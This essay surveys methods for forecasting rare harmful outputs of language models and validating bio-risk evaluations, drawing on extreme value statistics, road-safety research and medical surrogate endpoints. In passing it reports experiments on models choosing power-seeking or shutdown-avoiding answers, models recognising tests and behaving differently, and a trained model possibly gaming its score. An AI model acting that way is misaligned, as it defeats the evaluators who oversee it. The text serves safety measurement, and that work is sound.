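Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, replace the pass or fail with a probability. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model's reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The forecast works as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every query in the test.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. A probability of 50% has a score of 0.37, and one in a million has a score of −2.63.
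3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the test queries score at least that high. In a test of 1,000 queries, this is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth highest.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log(share) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *a* is negative.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected after release. The forecast score is ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, and the forecast probability is *p*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*))).

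The result is a forecast for the riskiest of the *n* queries. In the invented example below, the test has 1,000 queries, and the first two rows determine the line.

| Share of queries at least this risky | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.53 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.83 | 1 in 10 |
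| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | −0.14 | 1 in 3 |

Running each test query once would almost certainly produce no failures. But the score rises by 0.69 with each row, and the line implies that the riskiest of 100,000 queries would produce the bad output one time in ten.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates how large the largest values will be from a limited sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, for which the share of values above *x* is

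1 − exp(−exp(−(*x* − μ)/β))

where μ sets the location and β the spread. When *x* is large, exp(−(*x* − μ)/β) is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε for tiny ε. The logarithm of the share is then about −(*x* − μ)/β, which is a straight line in *x*.

The theory doesn't show that a language model's scores belong to the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues argue for this by analogy with the regular fall in models' prediction errors with longer training. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but only experiments can show how accurate the line is.

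The same line can also forecast what share of queries exceed a chosen danger level, and the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one bad output:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

A deployment can be risky even if each query is very unlikely to produce a bad output. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing one, the chance of at least one bad output is 63%.

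### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used random sets of 100 to 1,000 queries as tests and separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 to simulate deployment. The largest simulated deployment was 900 times the size of the smallest test.

One method forecasts the riskiest query's probability of failure by fitting a line to the top ten scores. For four versions of Claude from 2024, its forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by a factor of about 250. It also made the more dangerous error, underestimating the probability, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

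The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. For the overall error to be a factor of 50, the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by more than a thousandfold on average. The absolute errors were still small, averaging less than two percentage points, because most of the probabilities were very close to zero.

The line's advantage over the bell curve was far larger when predicting how many queries would exceed a danger level that no test query had reached. On average, the line was off by a factor of about six and the bell curve by several thousand. The bell curve's shape depends mostly on ordinary queries, so it can fit poorly at the far end, where a modest error makes the predicted count enormously wrong.

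Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence that contained the dangerous information. Researchers can compute this quickly, but a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each query and checked them for a key term. The forecasts, for up to 10,000 queries, were wrong by a factor of only about 1.5. When the riskiest query's probability passed 50% in deployment but not in the test, the forecast predicted this in three cases out of four.

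Jones and colleagues also forecast Claude's answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They asked the questions under up to 90,000 sets of standing instructions. Their forecasts of Claude's highest probability of choosing the bad answer were off by about five percentage points on average. They caution that a model's answers to such questions might not match its behaviour in open-ended use.

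In all these experiments, the simulated deployment was another sample of the same machine-written queries. Forecasting from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million, a thousand times further than Jones and colleagues checked. They expect the line to continue that far, but running enough queries to check would be far too expensive.

### Measuring small probabilities cheaply

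The forecast needs accurate elicitation probabilities, which are hard to get when a bad reply appears once in 10,000 attempts. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, sample *k* replies from the altered version, and correct for the alteration:

estimate = (1/*k*) × sum over harmful replies of (probability under the original model / probability under the altered model)

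Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and each was 1,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. Each harmful reply then counts as a thousandth of a reply, so the original model's estimated rate of harmful replies is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 replies sampled from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

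The method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The 10,000-sample estimates are rough for rare replies, though. For example, 10 harmful replies in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

Angell and colleagues then had another AI model, xAI's Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. Rewording alone often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor predictor of how often a model will reply harmfully when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

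To predict risk across wordings, they randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to an evaluation set and 70% to a deployment set. If *F*(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds τ is

1 − *F*(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of queries exceed the limit, 100 new queries have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. Angell and colleagues report that the evaluation set reliably predicted the chance of at least one such query in the deployment set.

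This check was easier than the one by Jones and colleagues because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. Also, with 25 rewordings of each request split at random, nearly every request would appear in both sets in slightly different words. A harder check would keep all rewordings of a request in one set, so that the deployment set contained requests the evaluators had never seen.

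The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often don't have. An AI judge decides which replies are harmful, and it can be wrong. The experiments covered single questions to small models that don't reason before answering, whereas the most worrying systems today are agents that work through long tasks.

### When the test misses a rare kind of query

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined why the straight-line forecast goes wrong. They split its error into three main parts:

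forecast − actual highest score ≈ noise + curvature − missing kinds

Fitting the line to only a few high scores makes the forecast noisy, and with ten scores the noise tends to make it too high. This may be why the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were more often too high than too low. Curvature can cause an error in either direction, because the true tail may bend away from the line. If scores rise faster than the line among the rarest queries, the forecast is too low.

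The last term matters when deployment contains a dangerous kind of query that the test missed. Suppose such queries make up 1 in 10,000. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none, while a million real queries would include about 100. When the test misses them, its top ten scores all come from ordinary queries, and the forecast will be too low if the rare kind is much riskier. Better curve fitting can't fix this if the ordinary queries carry no information about the rare ones.

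The problem also appeared with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took user messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, their forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. The deployment set was only about eight times as large as the test set, well within the thousandfold range over which Jones and colleagues had reported good results.

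Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a larger deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. In one experiment without safeguards, this made a small language model more predictable by making it worse at keeping a password secret. Its highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked adjustments that would raise a query's risk score.

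With that restriction, training cut the squared forecast error in the password game about 60-fold, compared with less than 6-fold for training aimed only at lowering the risk. In a simple simulated world where an agent had to avoid traps, the reduction was 14-fold, no better than the 15-fold from training the agent to do its task well. After a further statistical correction to both, the reductions were 52-fold and 26-fold, respectively.

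Results on the real toxic prompts were more modest. In the first attempts, both the new method and ordinary safety training ruined the model's replies. A gentler version left the replies normal, reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecast for 33 of the 40 sets of prompts the researchers had kept out of training. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models are thought to have.

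A model trained this way might also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply, after the part that the score covers. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a version of the game with stricter instructions. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 longer replies, while the trained model leaked it in none. However, only a developer can use this approach. An outside evaluator has to forecast the behaviour of whatever model the developer supplies.

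### Near-collisions and crashes

Road engineers faced the same problem much earlier. Serious crashes at a junction are so rare that engineers may need years of records to judge whether the junction is dangerous, but near-collisions happen every day. An older approach estimated crashes by multiplying the number of near-collisions by a fixed ratio of crashes to near-collisions. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains that extreme value theory removes the need for that ratio, but that the theory assumes traffic behaves smoothly enough to extrapolate to events nobody has observed.

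Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, used eight hours of observation to estimate how often vehicles crash at right angles at junctions with traffic lights. At 7 of 12 junctions, the estimate fell within the range compatible with past crash records. The estimates were imprecise because the observation period was short. In a simulation, they found that three to six weeks of observation would be about as precise as four years of crash counts.

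A recent test used computer-generated traffic, which is closer to the AI experiments. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, simulated five junctions in Leeds. For each near-collision, they recorded the smallest time to collision, meaning the time left before the vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A crash corresponds to a time of zero. They then fitted a curve to the closest near-collisions, in which the share that come more than *y* seconds closer than a chosen threshold is

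(1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the spread of the tail and ξ sets its shape. Substituting the time between the threshold and zero into the formula gives the estimated share that are crashes.

Liu and colleagues compared the results with police records from 2021 to 2023. When they made a forecast from each of five simulated hours and averaged the forecasts, the average fell within the 95% range from the records at all five junctions. When they pooled the same five hours before fitting the curve, the forecast fell within the range at three junctions. With an older simulator, in which cars follow simple rules, no junction's forecast fell within the range.

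The forecast depends heavily on the tail's shape. If ξ is negative, the curve stops at *y* = σ/|ξ|, and anything beyond that point has zero probability under the model. In one of the pooled forecasts, the fitted curve for a junction stopped 1.27 seconds past the threshold, but a crash corresponded to 1.5 seconds past it. The forecast was therefore zero crashes, although the police had recorded two in three years.

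Five successes out of five are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the ranges from the police records are wide. Three crashes in three years, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 a year. A guess of one crash a year at every junction would have been within the range at four of the five, with a slightly smaller average error than either set of forecasts. But knowing that one a year was a good guess would have required crash records, which the method is meant to do without.

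The simulator produced realistic near-collisions but not realistic crashes. Counting its crashes directly would have given an estimate of more than 47,000 a year at a junction where police recorded fewer than three. Liu and colleagues suggest that the driving data behind the simulator contained too few crashes for it to learn from. Machine-written queries could have a similar weakness if they imitate ordinary requests well but the most dangerous ones badly.

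The accuracy of a forecast also depends on statistical choices. Niu, Sayed and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-comparison of different extreme value modeling techniques*, compared several methods of estimating crashes at four Canadian junctions. A threshold that varied with conditions gave more accurate estimates than a fixed one, and the better type of model could depend on how the researchers measured closeness to a crash. Road engineers can use crash records to choose between methods, but an evaluator has no such records for a failure that has never occurred.

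### Conditions that attackers can break

A forecast of this kind needs test queries from the same distribution as real use. For ordinary users, a developer can get close to that by sampling past conversations or running a small trial release. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, but they didn't test what happens then. Unlike ordinary users, attackers look for the riskiest query and can share it with others, so the proportion of dangerous queries could rise quickly even if the model doesn't change.

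Schwarzer and Niekum measured the effect of one such mismatch in the password game. Drawing the test queries only from the mildest kind of prompt raised the original model's squared forecast error from 3.1 to 13.8. Training with the same mismatch removed most of the increase, but it required samples of the harsher prompts, which a developer can't collect for an attack that nobody has invented yet. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test also breaks the condition, even if the test queries are representative.

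The forecast also depends on the tail of the distribution keeping its shape. If a developer updates the model or its filters, the system may respond differently to the riskiest queries, so the old forecast may no longer apply. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as queries come in, which would catch gradual changes better than sudden ones.

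Even an accurate forecast of how often an output occurs doesn't measure the harm it does. Time to collision has the same limitation, since a gentle bump in a queue and a fatal crash both have a time of zero. To estimate the frequency of severe crashes, Arun, Haque and colleagues added a second measure in *A bivariate extreme value model for estimating crash frequency by severity* (2021), the change in a vehicle's speed that a collision would cause. At two junctions in Brisbane, the most extreme values of the two measures were only weakly related, so an engineer couldn't infer the severity of a crash from the time to collision.

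Arun, Haque and colleagues later found, in *How many are enough?* (2022), that adding more measures of closeness didn't necessarily improve the predictions. They also warned that the change in speed only approximates injury, because injury also depends on the vehicles' structure and the people inside.

Road researchers can link a vehicle's change in speed during a crash to injuries because they have data on both from many crashes. An evaluator could grade each harmful reply by how much it would help an attacker, and forecast the highest grades. But estimating deaths or losses from those grades would require records of what people did with such replies.

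## How an evaluation could be validated for severe outcomes

Medical researchers can often compare a cheap measure with the deaths it is supposed to predict, because those deaths happen without researchers causing them. Even so, regulators have licensed some drugs that improved the measure but later turned out to increase deaths. AI evaluators have a harder problem because they may not cause a severe harm, such as an epidemic, to check whether a test predicted it. They can validate only the links between score and harm that are safe to test.

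### Substitute endpoints in medicine

A surrogate endpoint is a measure that a clinical trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about, such as tumour size instead of survival. A well-known failure of one occurred in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors hoped that suppressing those beats with drugs would save lives. Journal Watch (1991) reports that 63 of the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide (8.3%) died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo (3.5%). The researchers had enrolled only people whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the drugs had succeeded on the surrogate measure. The researchers abandoned both drugs and, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), continued with a third.

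Researchers who rely on a surrogate can also overlook deaths in their own data. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a small trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, in which 9 of 48 patients on the drug died within six weeks, compared with 1 of 47 on a placebo. In the sixth week, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients with heart recordings had severe irregular heartbeats, compared with 13 of 34 on the placebo. The researchers called the drug effective and said they had not designed the study to evaluate survival. But only living patients can have a heart recording, so the drug would have looked better on this measure if it had killed the patients with the worst heart problems.

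*Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) explains that a surrogate may be associated with the outcome without causing it, or may lie on only one of several paths to it. A treatment may also do harm in a way the surrogate doesn't measure. Similarly, an AI model that helps novices answer more laboratory questions might also make them too confident to notice a ruined culture.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test for surrogates. Later researchers turned it into four criteria:

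1. The treatment affects the outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The surrogate is related to the outcome.
4. The surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference.

In an AI trial, the treatment is access to a model. If the surrogate is a written test that people take with whatever help they have, the fourth criterion requires that people with equal scores be equally likely to finish the laboratory work, whether or not they used a model. The test would not meet this criterion if people who copied correct answers from a model understood them less well than those who worked them out.

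*How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains that the fourth criterion is hard to verify because single trials usually had too little statistical power. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that even a surrogate that meets all four criteria can mislead, because a third factor, such as a patient's general health, may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. This can lead to a "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome, even though patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes.

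Statisticians therefore began to compare many trials. They plot each trial as a point on a graph of the treatment's effect on the outcome against its effect on the surrogate. If the points lie close to a line, researchers can use the effect on the surrogate in a new trial to predict the effect on the outcome. The R² of this line, called the trial-level R², differs from the individual-level R², which measures how well the surrogate predicts the outcome from patient to patient. CAST shows why the distinction matters, because extra heartbeats identified the patients at higher risk, but suppressing the beats didn't reduce that risk.

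Blood pressure is among the surrogates that passed validation. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite an analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger reductions in blood pressure went with larger reductions in strokes, heart failure and deaths. The relationship differed between types of drug, and Manyara and colleagues say researchers need more evidence before assuming it holds for a surgical treatment that lowers blood pressure. Similarly, a relationship between scores and uplift measured for chatbots might not hold for agents that operate laboratory robots.

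Many surrogates in use have much weaker support. Weir and Taylor cite a review of US cancer drug approvals that relied on surrogates. The reviewers found no documented correlation between the surrogate and survival for 61% of the approvals, and a consistently high correlation for only 5%. Another review found that trials with surrogates reported treatment effects 28% to 48% larger, on average, than trials that measured the outcomes themselves.

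Vaccine researchers use similar methods to check correlates of protection, the immune responses that inspired SecureBio's "correlates of uplift". *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* adapts the methods to highly effective vaccines, which are harder to study because so few vaccinated people fall ill. If only 5 of 20,000 do, researchers have just those five cases to show them which antibody levels fail to protect. AI trials have the same problem when hardly anyone completes the task. Vaccine researchers can get more cases by enlarging the trial or waiting for more infections, but AI evaluators don't have the option of waiting for more epidemics.

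### How many trials AI has

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists nine public evaluations of uplift on harmful tasks, by three AI companies and RAND. In six, people planned, did research or answered questions. Four were published without the number of participants, four without a figure for uplift, and only one with its data. The two larger biology studies of February 2026 bring the total to eleven, but of those, only the Active Site trial measured laboratory work on a large scale.

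The results of the small studies also differ. In the test Anthropic reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, people drafting plans to acquire bioweapons scored 2.1 times as high with AI help as without it. In a later Anthropic test of the same kind, the ratio for that model was 1.5, and the difference between people with and without help was not statistically significant.

The closest thing to a series of trials is a task about reconstructing a virus, on which Anthropic reported uplift ratios of 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. Uplift rose with each newer model, but scores on almost every benchmark also rose over that period. These three results would therefore appear to validate nearly any benchmark, including one unrelated to biology.

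According to Weir and Taylor, Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments considers the evidence for a surrogate highly reliable only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is at least 0.85. AI is far from having a surrogate validated to this standard. If seven uplift trials showed a correlation of 0.95 between benchmark gains and uplift, the lower end of the interval would be about 0.69. Reaching 0.85 would take about 15 trials with the same correlation, or more than 80 if the correlation was 0.90. This calculation also assumes that each trial measures uplift exactly, although a trial with nine successes measures it very roughly.

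A less demanding idea from medicine is the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that lets researchers predict some improvement in the outcome. Evaluators could look for the smallest rise in a benchmark score that reliably predicts additional uplift. Knowing that threshold would help them interpret results such as GPT-5.6 Sol's nine-point gain in rare biology knowledge, but estimating it also requires several trials.

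### Testing one link at a time

With so few trials, evaluators have to collect evidence from several designs, each of which tests a different part of the chain.

| Design | Link it tests |
|---|---|
| Harmless stand-in tasks of increasing difficulty | From success at one task to success at a harder one |
| Errors reported by severity band | Whichever link the mapping covers |
| Trials with extra capable people and hard tasks | From access to a model to what the likeliest attackers could do |
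| Uplift trials repeated with newer models | From benchmark score to what people can do |
| Physical checks of agents' work | From an agent's score to a physical result |
| Near-miss records | From ability to a harmful act |

None of these designs tests the last step, from a harmful act to the damage it causes. Evidence about that step has to come from natural epidemics, past attacks and studies of how societies respond.

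### Stand-in tasks

Stand-in tasks are safe tasks that resemble a dangerous one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests rating every task on 18 features, such as its complexity, the knowledge and tools it requires, and how easily others could detect it. A formula would convert the ratings into a similarity score for any two tasks. Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to learn how similar two tasks must be for uplift on one to predict uplift on the other.

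In a worked example, designing a way to make a harmless protein stands in for planning how to acquire dangerous biological materials. The two tasks have a similarity of 0.78, which gives the stand-in an 88% chance of being valid. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* states that the numbers behind this result are assumptions for illustration. Under the same assumptions, a stand-in with zero similarity to the dangerous task would still have a 68% chance of being valid, so researchers would have to replace the assumed numbers with measured values before using the formula.

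The method also requires measuring uplift on the target task, which researchers can do only if that task is harmless too. They could get closer to the dangerous task with a series of increasingly difficult ones, such as growing bacteria, assembling DNA, making a simple harmless virus and making a more complex one. They would use uplift on the first three to predict uplift on the fourth. If the prediction failed, they would have little reason to trust a prediction for a dangerous virus. If it succeeded, they would know that the relationship held at least one step beyond the data.

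*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* sets the passing standard for a stand-in at an R² above 0.25 on new data, but its appendix recommends a correlation of at least 0.25. This second standard is much lower, because a correlation of 0.25 corresponds to an R² of about 0.06. Predictions that just met the appendix's standard would have a typical error only 3% smaller than the error from always guessing the average.

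Suppose researchers check a stand-in evaluation against 100 harmless tasks, measuring how many percentage points a model adds to novices' success rate. Even with a higher standard, this check wouldn't test the severe range of outcomes.

| Tasks | Actual uplift | Predicted uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 45 | 30 points | 30 points |
| 5 | 40 points | 30 points |
| 5 | 80 points | 30 points |

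The R² is 0.53, more than twice the required value, because the predictions are perfect for 90 of the tasks. But for the ten tasks with the most uplift, which matter most for severe harm, the predictions are always too low and don't distinguish an uplift of 40 points from one of 80.

R² also depends on which tasks the researchers choose. If predictions have a typical error of 10 points and the actual uplifts have a standard deviation of 12 points, the R² is about 0.31. Adding some very easy and very hard tasks might increase that standard deviation to 30 points, which would raise the R² to about 0.89 even if the typical error stayed at 10 points.

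### Getting evidence from the severe range

Researchers can expose this kind of failure by reporting errors separately for low, middle and high predictions. Grouping by prediction keeps shrinkage out of the comparison. They should also report how many observations each band contains. If the top band has five, that is too few to trust either a small error or a separate formula for the severe range, like the one for very sick cancer patients.

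Researchers can fill the top band by recruiting more of the people who might reach it. Suppose one novice in 20 is unusually able, and 40% of these able novices finish a procedure with a model's help, compared with 1% of the others. A random group of 200 would include about ten able novices. If four of them finished, the plausible range for their true success rate would be 12% to 74%. If researchers instead recruited 100 able novices and 40 finished, the range would narrow to 30% to 50%. To estimate the success rate of all novices, they would weight the two groups by their shares of the novice population (0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 3%).

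Researchers have to identify the able participants before the trial, for instance with a practical test. Selecting them afterwards by how well they did would repeat the mistake in the lorcainide analysis, since the model may have affected who did well. Hong and colleagues' analysis of people who attended nearly every session has a milder form of this problem, because novices who were making no progress may have stopped coming.

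Trained people are even more important to study if SecureBio is right that the first offenders will already be almost capable of causing severe harm. In an essay published by METR, someone who helped run the Active Site trial argues that researchers should start piloting trials with experts now. The writer expects these trials to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit, success at original research is difficult to define, and work with possible military uses needs stricter oversight.

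### Physical checks and near misses

Researchers can also test whether something an AI agent has designed on a computer works. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three tasks that correspond to steps towards obtaining a dangerous DNA sequence. The agents had to design DNA fragments that would join correctly, disguise fragments from the screening that DNA companies use, and program a laboratory robot to join fragments. Experts averaged 33%, 22% and 20% of the available points on these tasks, and every model did better than the median expert on the tasks it didn't refuse.

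For the robot task, the researchers then used a real robot and harmless DNA from a commercial kit. OpenAI's o4-mini-high received photographs of the robot's workspace and wrote the program, while a person supplied the starting information and passed on error messages. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts produced the right DNA.

The agents had done worse in simulation than in the laboratory. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agents didn't always check their own work in simulation, whereas the person in the laboratory kept returning error messages until the program ran. A benchmark score can therefore be too low because the test gives less feedback than a real user would.

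Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%. The experiment also covered only one model, so it can't show whether higher-scoring models do better in the laboratory. To test that, researchers would also have to run programs from weak models, including some they expected to fail. Such checks cost little compared with an eight-week trial, and they will become more relevant if attackers can leave more of the work to machines.

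*ABC-Bench*'s comparison with experts is less convincing than its physical test. The experts had to write code for problems they would normally solve with specialised design software, and some lost points through programming errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend letting experts use their usual tools.

Near-miss records, such as those of the 2026 cyber incidents, provide evidence about whether the ability to cause harm leads to attempts, which no laboratory can test. They could help validate a score if they also included each model's score and the runs without an incident. DNA companies could keep comparable records of suspicious orders, although it would often be hard to learn whether the customer had used AI.

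### How many people a trial needs

A trial needs enough participants to distinguish a real effect from chance. If *p*₁ is the success rate without a model and *p*₂ the rate with one, the number of people required in each group is roughly

*n* = *k* × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *k* is 7.85 for a 5% significance level and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends 95% power for dangerous capabilities, since missing an effect is worse than a false alarm. That raises *k* to about 13.

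| Success rate without and with a model | Per group, 80% power | Per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 25% | 46 | 76 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 710 |
| 1% and 5% | 280 | 470 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 3,800 |

The largest laboratory trial so far had groups of 77 and 76 people. A trial of that size has a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold rise from 5% to 25%, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gives as an example of the smallest effect a trial should be able to detect. The chance falls to 80% if the true rate with a model is about 19%, and is lower still for smaller rises.

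Harder tasks need larger trials because fewer people succeed at them. At the Active Site trial's cost of about $12,400 per participant, two groups of 2,300 would cost $57 million. The real cost would probably be lower, because METR says most of the costs are fixed. Even so, it would be difficult to find 4,600 suitable novices and enough laboratory space. Researchers can save money by measuring an easier step that more people complete, but they would then need evidence that success at that step predicts success at the whole task.

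*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends equivalence testing for trials that find no significant difference. Researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then claim safety only if the data rule out anything larger. The Active Site result is compatible with a gain of up to about 7 percentage points, so it would pass with a limit of 10 points but fail with a limit of 5.

### Repeating trials at a reasonable cost

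METR's essay proposes holding large trials about twice a year and using the results to validate the benchmarks that companies run on each new model. Four new leading models came out during the Active Site trial, but adding another model to a trial is fairly simple, so one trial could compare several. If evidence were needed constantly, researchers could keep a trial running and give new participants the latest models.

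*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* describes how the results could be used in an equation that predicts uplift from a weighted sum of benchmark scores. Researchers would estimate the weights from past trials and run a new trial when the predicted uplift passed a set limit. The equation needs many more trials than benchmarks. With three of each, one can normally choose weights that fit the results perfectly, even if the benchmarks have nothing to do with uplift. At two trials a year with one model each, the 15 trials in the German example would take more than seven years. Testing three models in each trial would produce 15 results in two and a half years, though results from models that share a comparison group aren't fully independent.

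METR's proposal also works only if a company can strengthen a model's safeguards after release, so it doesn't suit models with published weights or harms that could occur before the next trial. Good filters can take months to build, so METR advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

Regulators have to decide how much of this work to demand. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* that EU law has, since August 2025, required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, and that these evaluations, like other EU measures, must be proportionate. A proportionate measure must be suitable for a legitimate aim and necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work equally well, and its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. Mougán and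 colleagues say regulators lack methods for deciding when an evaluation meets this test.

Requiring a separate 4,600-person trial for every release would probably be hard to justify. The results would arrive after the release decision, and companies could get much of the same information at a lower cost to each by sharing a trial. Requiring the leading developers to contribute to a shared trial would be easier to justify, particularly if their models already do well on every quick test. A small developer whose model clearly lacks the relevant knowledge could reasonably rely on benchmarks alone.

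### Reporting standards

Better reporting costs much less than new trials. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers report chemical and biological benchmarks. Under it, developers should state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, which safeguards were active and how long they had to interpret the results before release. If publishing a detail could help attackers, developers can give it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

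McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation. A developer could follow it perfectly while reporting a test that has little to do with harm. The checklist covers which threat a test is relevant to, but not measurements of how well the score predicts an outcome. CONSORT-Surrogate, the medical standard by Manyara and colleagues, comes closer because researchers who follow it report the evidence that their surrogate is valid, or the lack of it, and whether that evidence applies to the treatment and patients in question. If STREAM had a similar item, developers could answer it in a few sentences, though for now they would usually have to report that no such evidence exists.

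Publishing a standard doesn't ensure that researchers follow it. Health economists have had one for mappings since 2015, a 23-item checklist called MAPS. *Review and critical appraisal of studies mapping from quality of life* (Dakin, Abel and colleagues, 2018) checked 17 mapping papers from 2016 against it, and only two met every item at least partly. Nine of the 17 tested a formula on outside data, but none of them described the outside patients adequately, so readers couldn't tell whether the test included enough very sick people to reveal errors in the severe range.

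### Choosing a threshold when misses cost more

Even with a validated score, a developer still has to choose how high it should be before adding safeguards. That threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to restrict a harmless one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models can give dangerous help, and restricting a harmless model counts as a loss of one unit. The last three columns show the total loss under each policy if missing a dangerous model counts as a loss of 1, 100 or 1,000 units.

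| Models restricted | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models restricted | Miss costs 1 | Miss costs 100 | Miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 80 or more | 40 | 45 | 85 | 4,045 | 40,045 |
| Score of 60 or more | 10 | 270 | 280 | 1,270 | 10,270 |
| Score of 40 or more | 1 | 630 | 631 | 730 | 1,630 |
| All models | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

If both errors are equally bad, the best threshold is 80. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 40, even though it restricts 630 harmless models. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, it is best to restrict every model, so the test no longer affects the decision. In general, if a miss is *r* times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should add safeguards when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/(1 + *r*), which is about 1% for *r* = 100.

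With 77 people per group, a one-sided test at the usual 5% significance level would detect a rise from 5% to 10% only about a third of the time. Raising the level to 20%, and so accepting a 20% risk of a false alarm, would increase the chance of detecting it to about 63% without recruiting anyone else. A positive result at the 20% level would be weak evidence for a scientific claim, but it could justify keeping safeguards in place until a larger trial.

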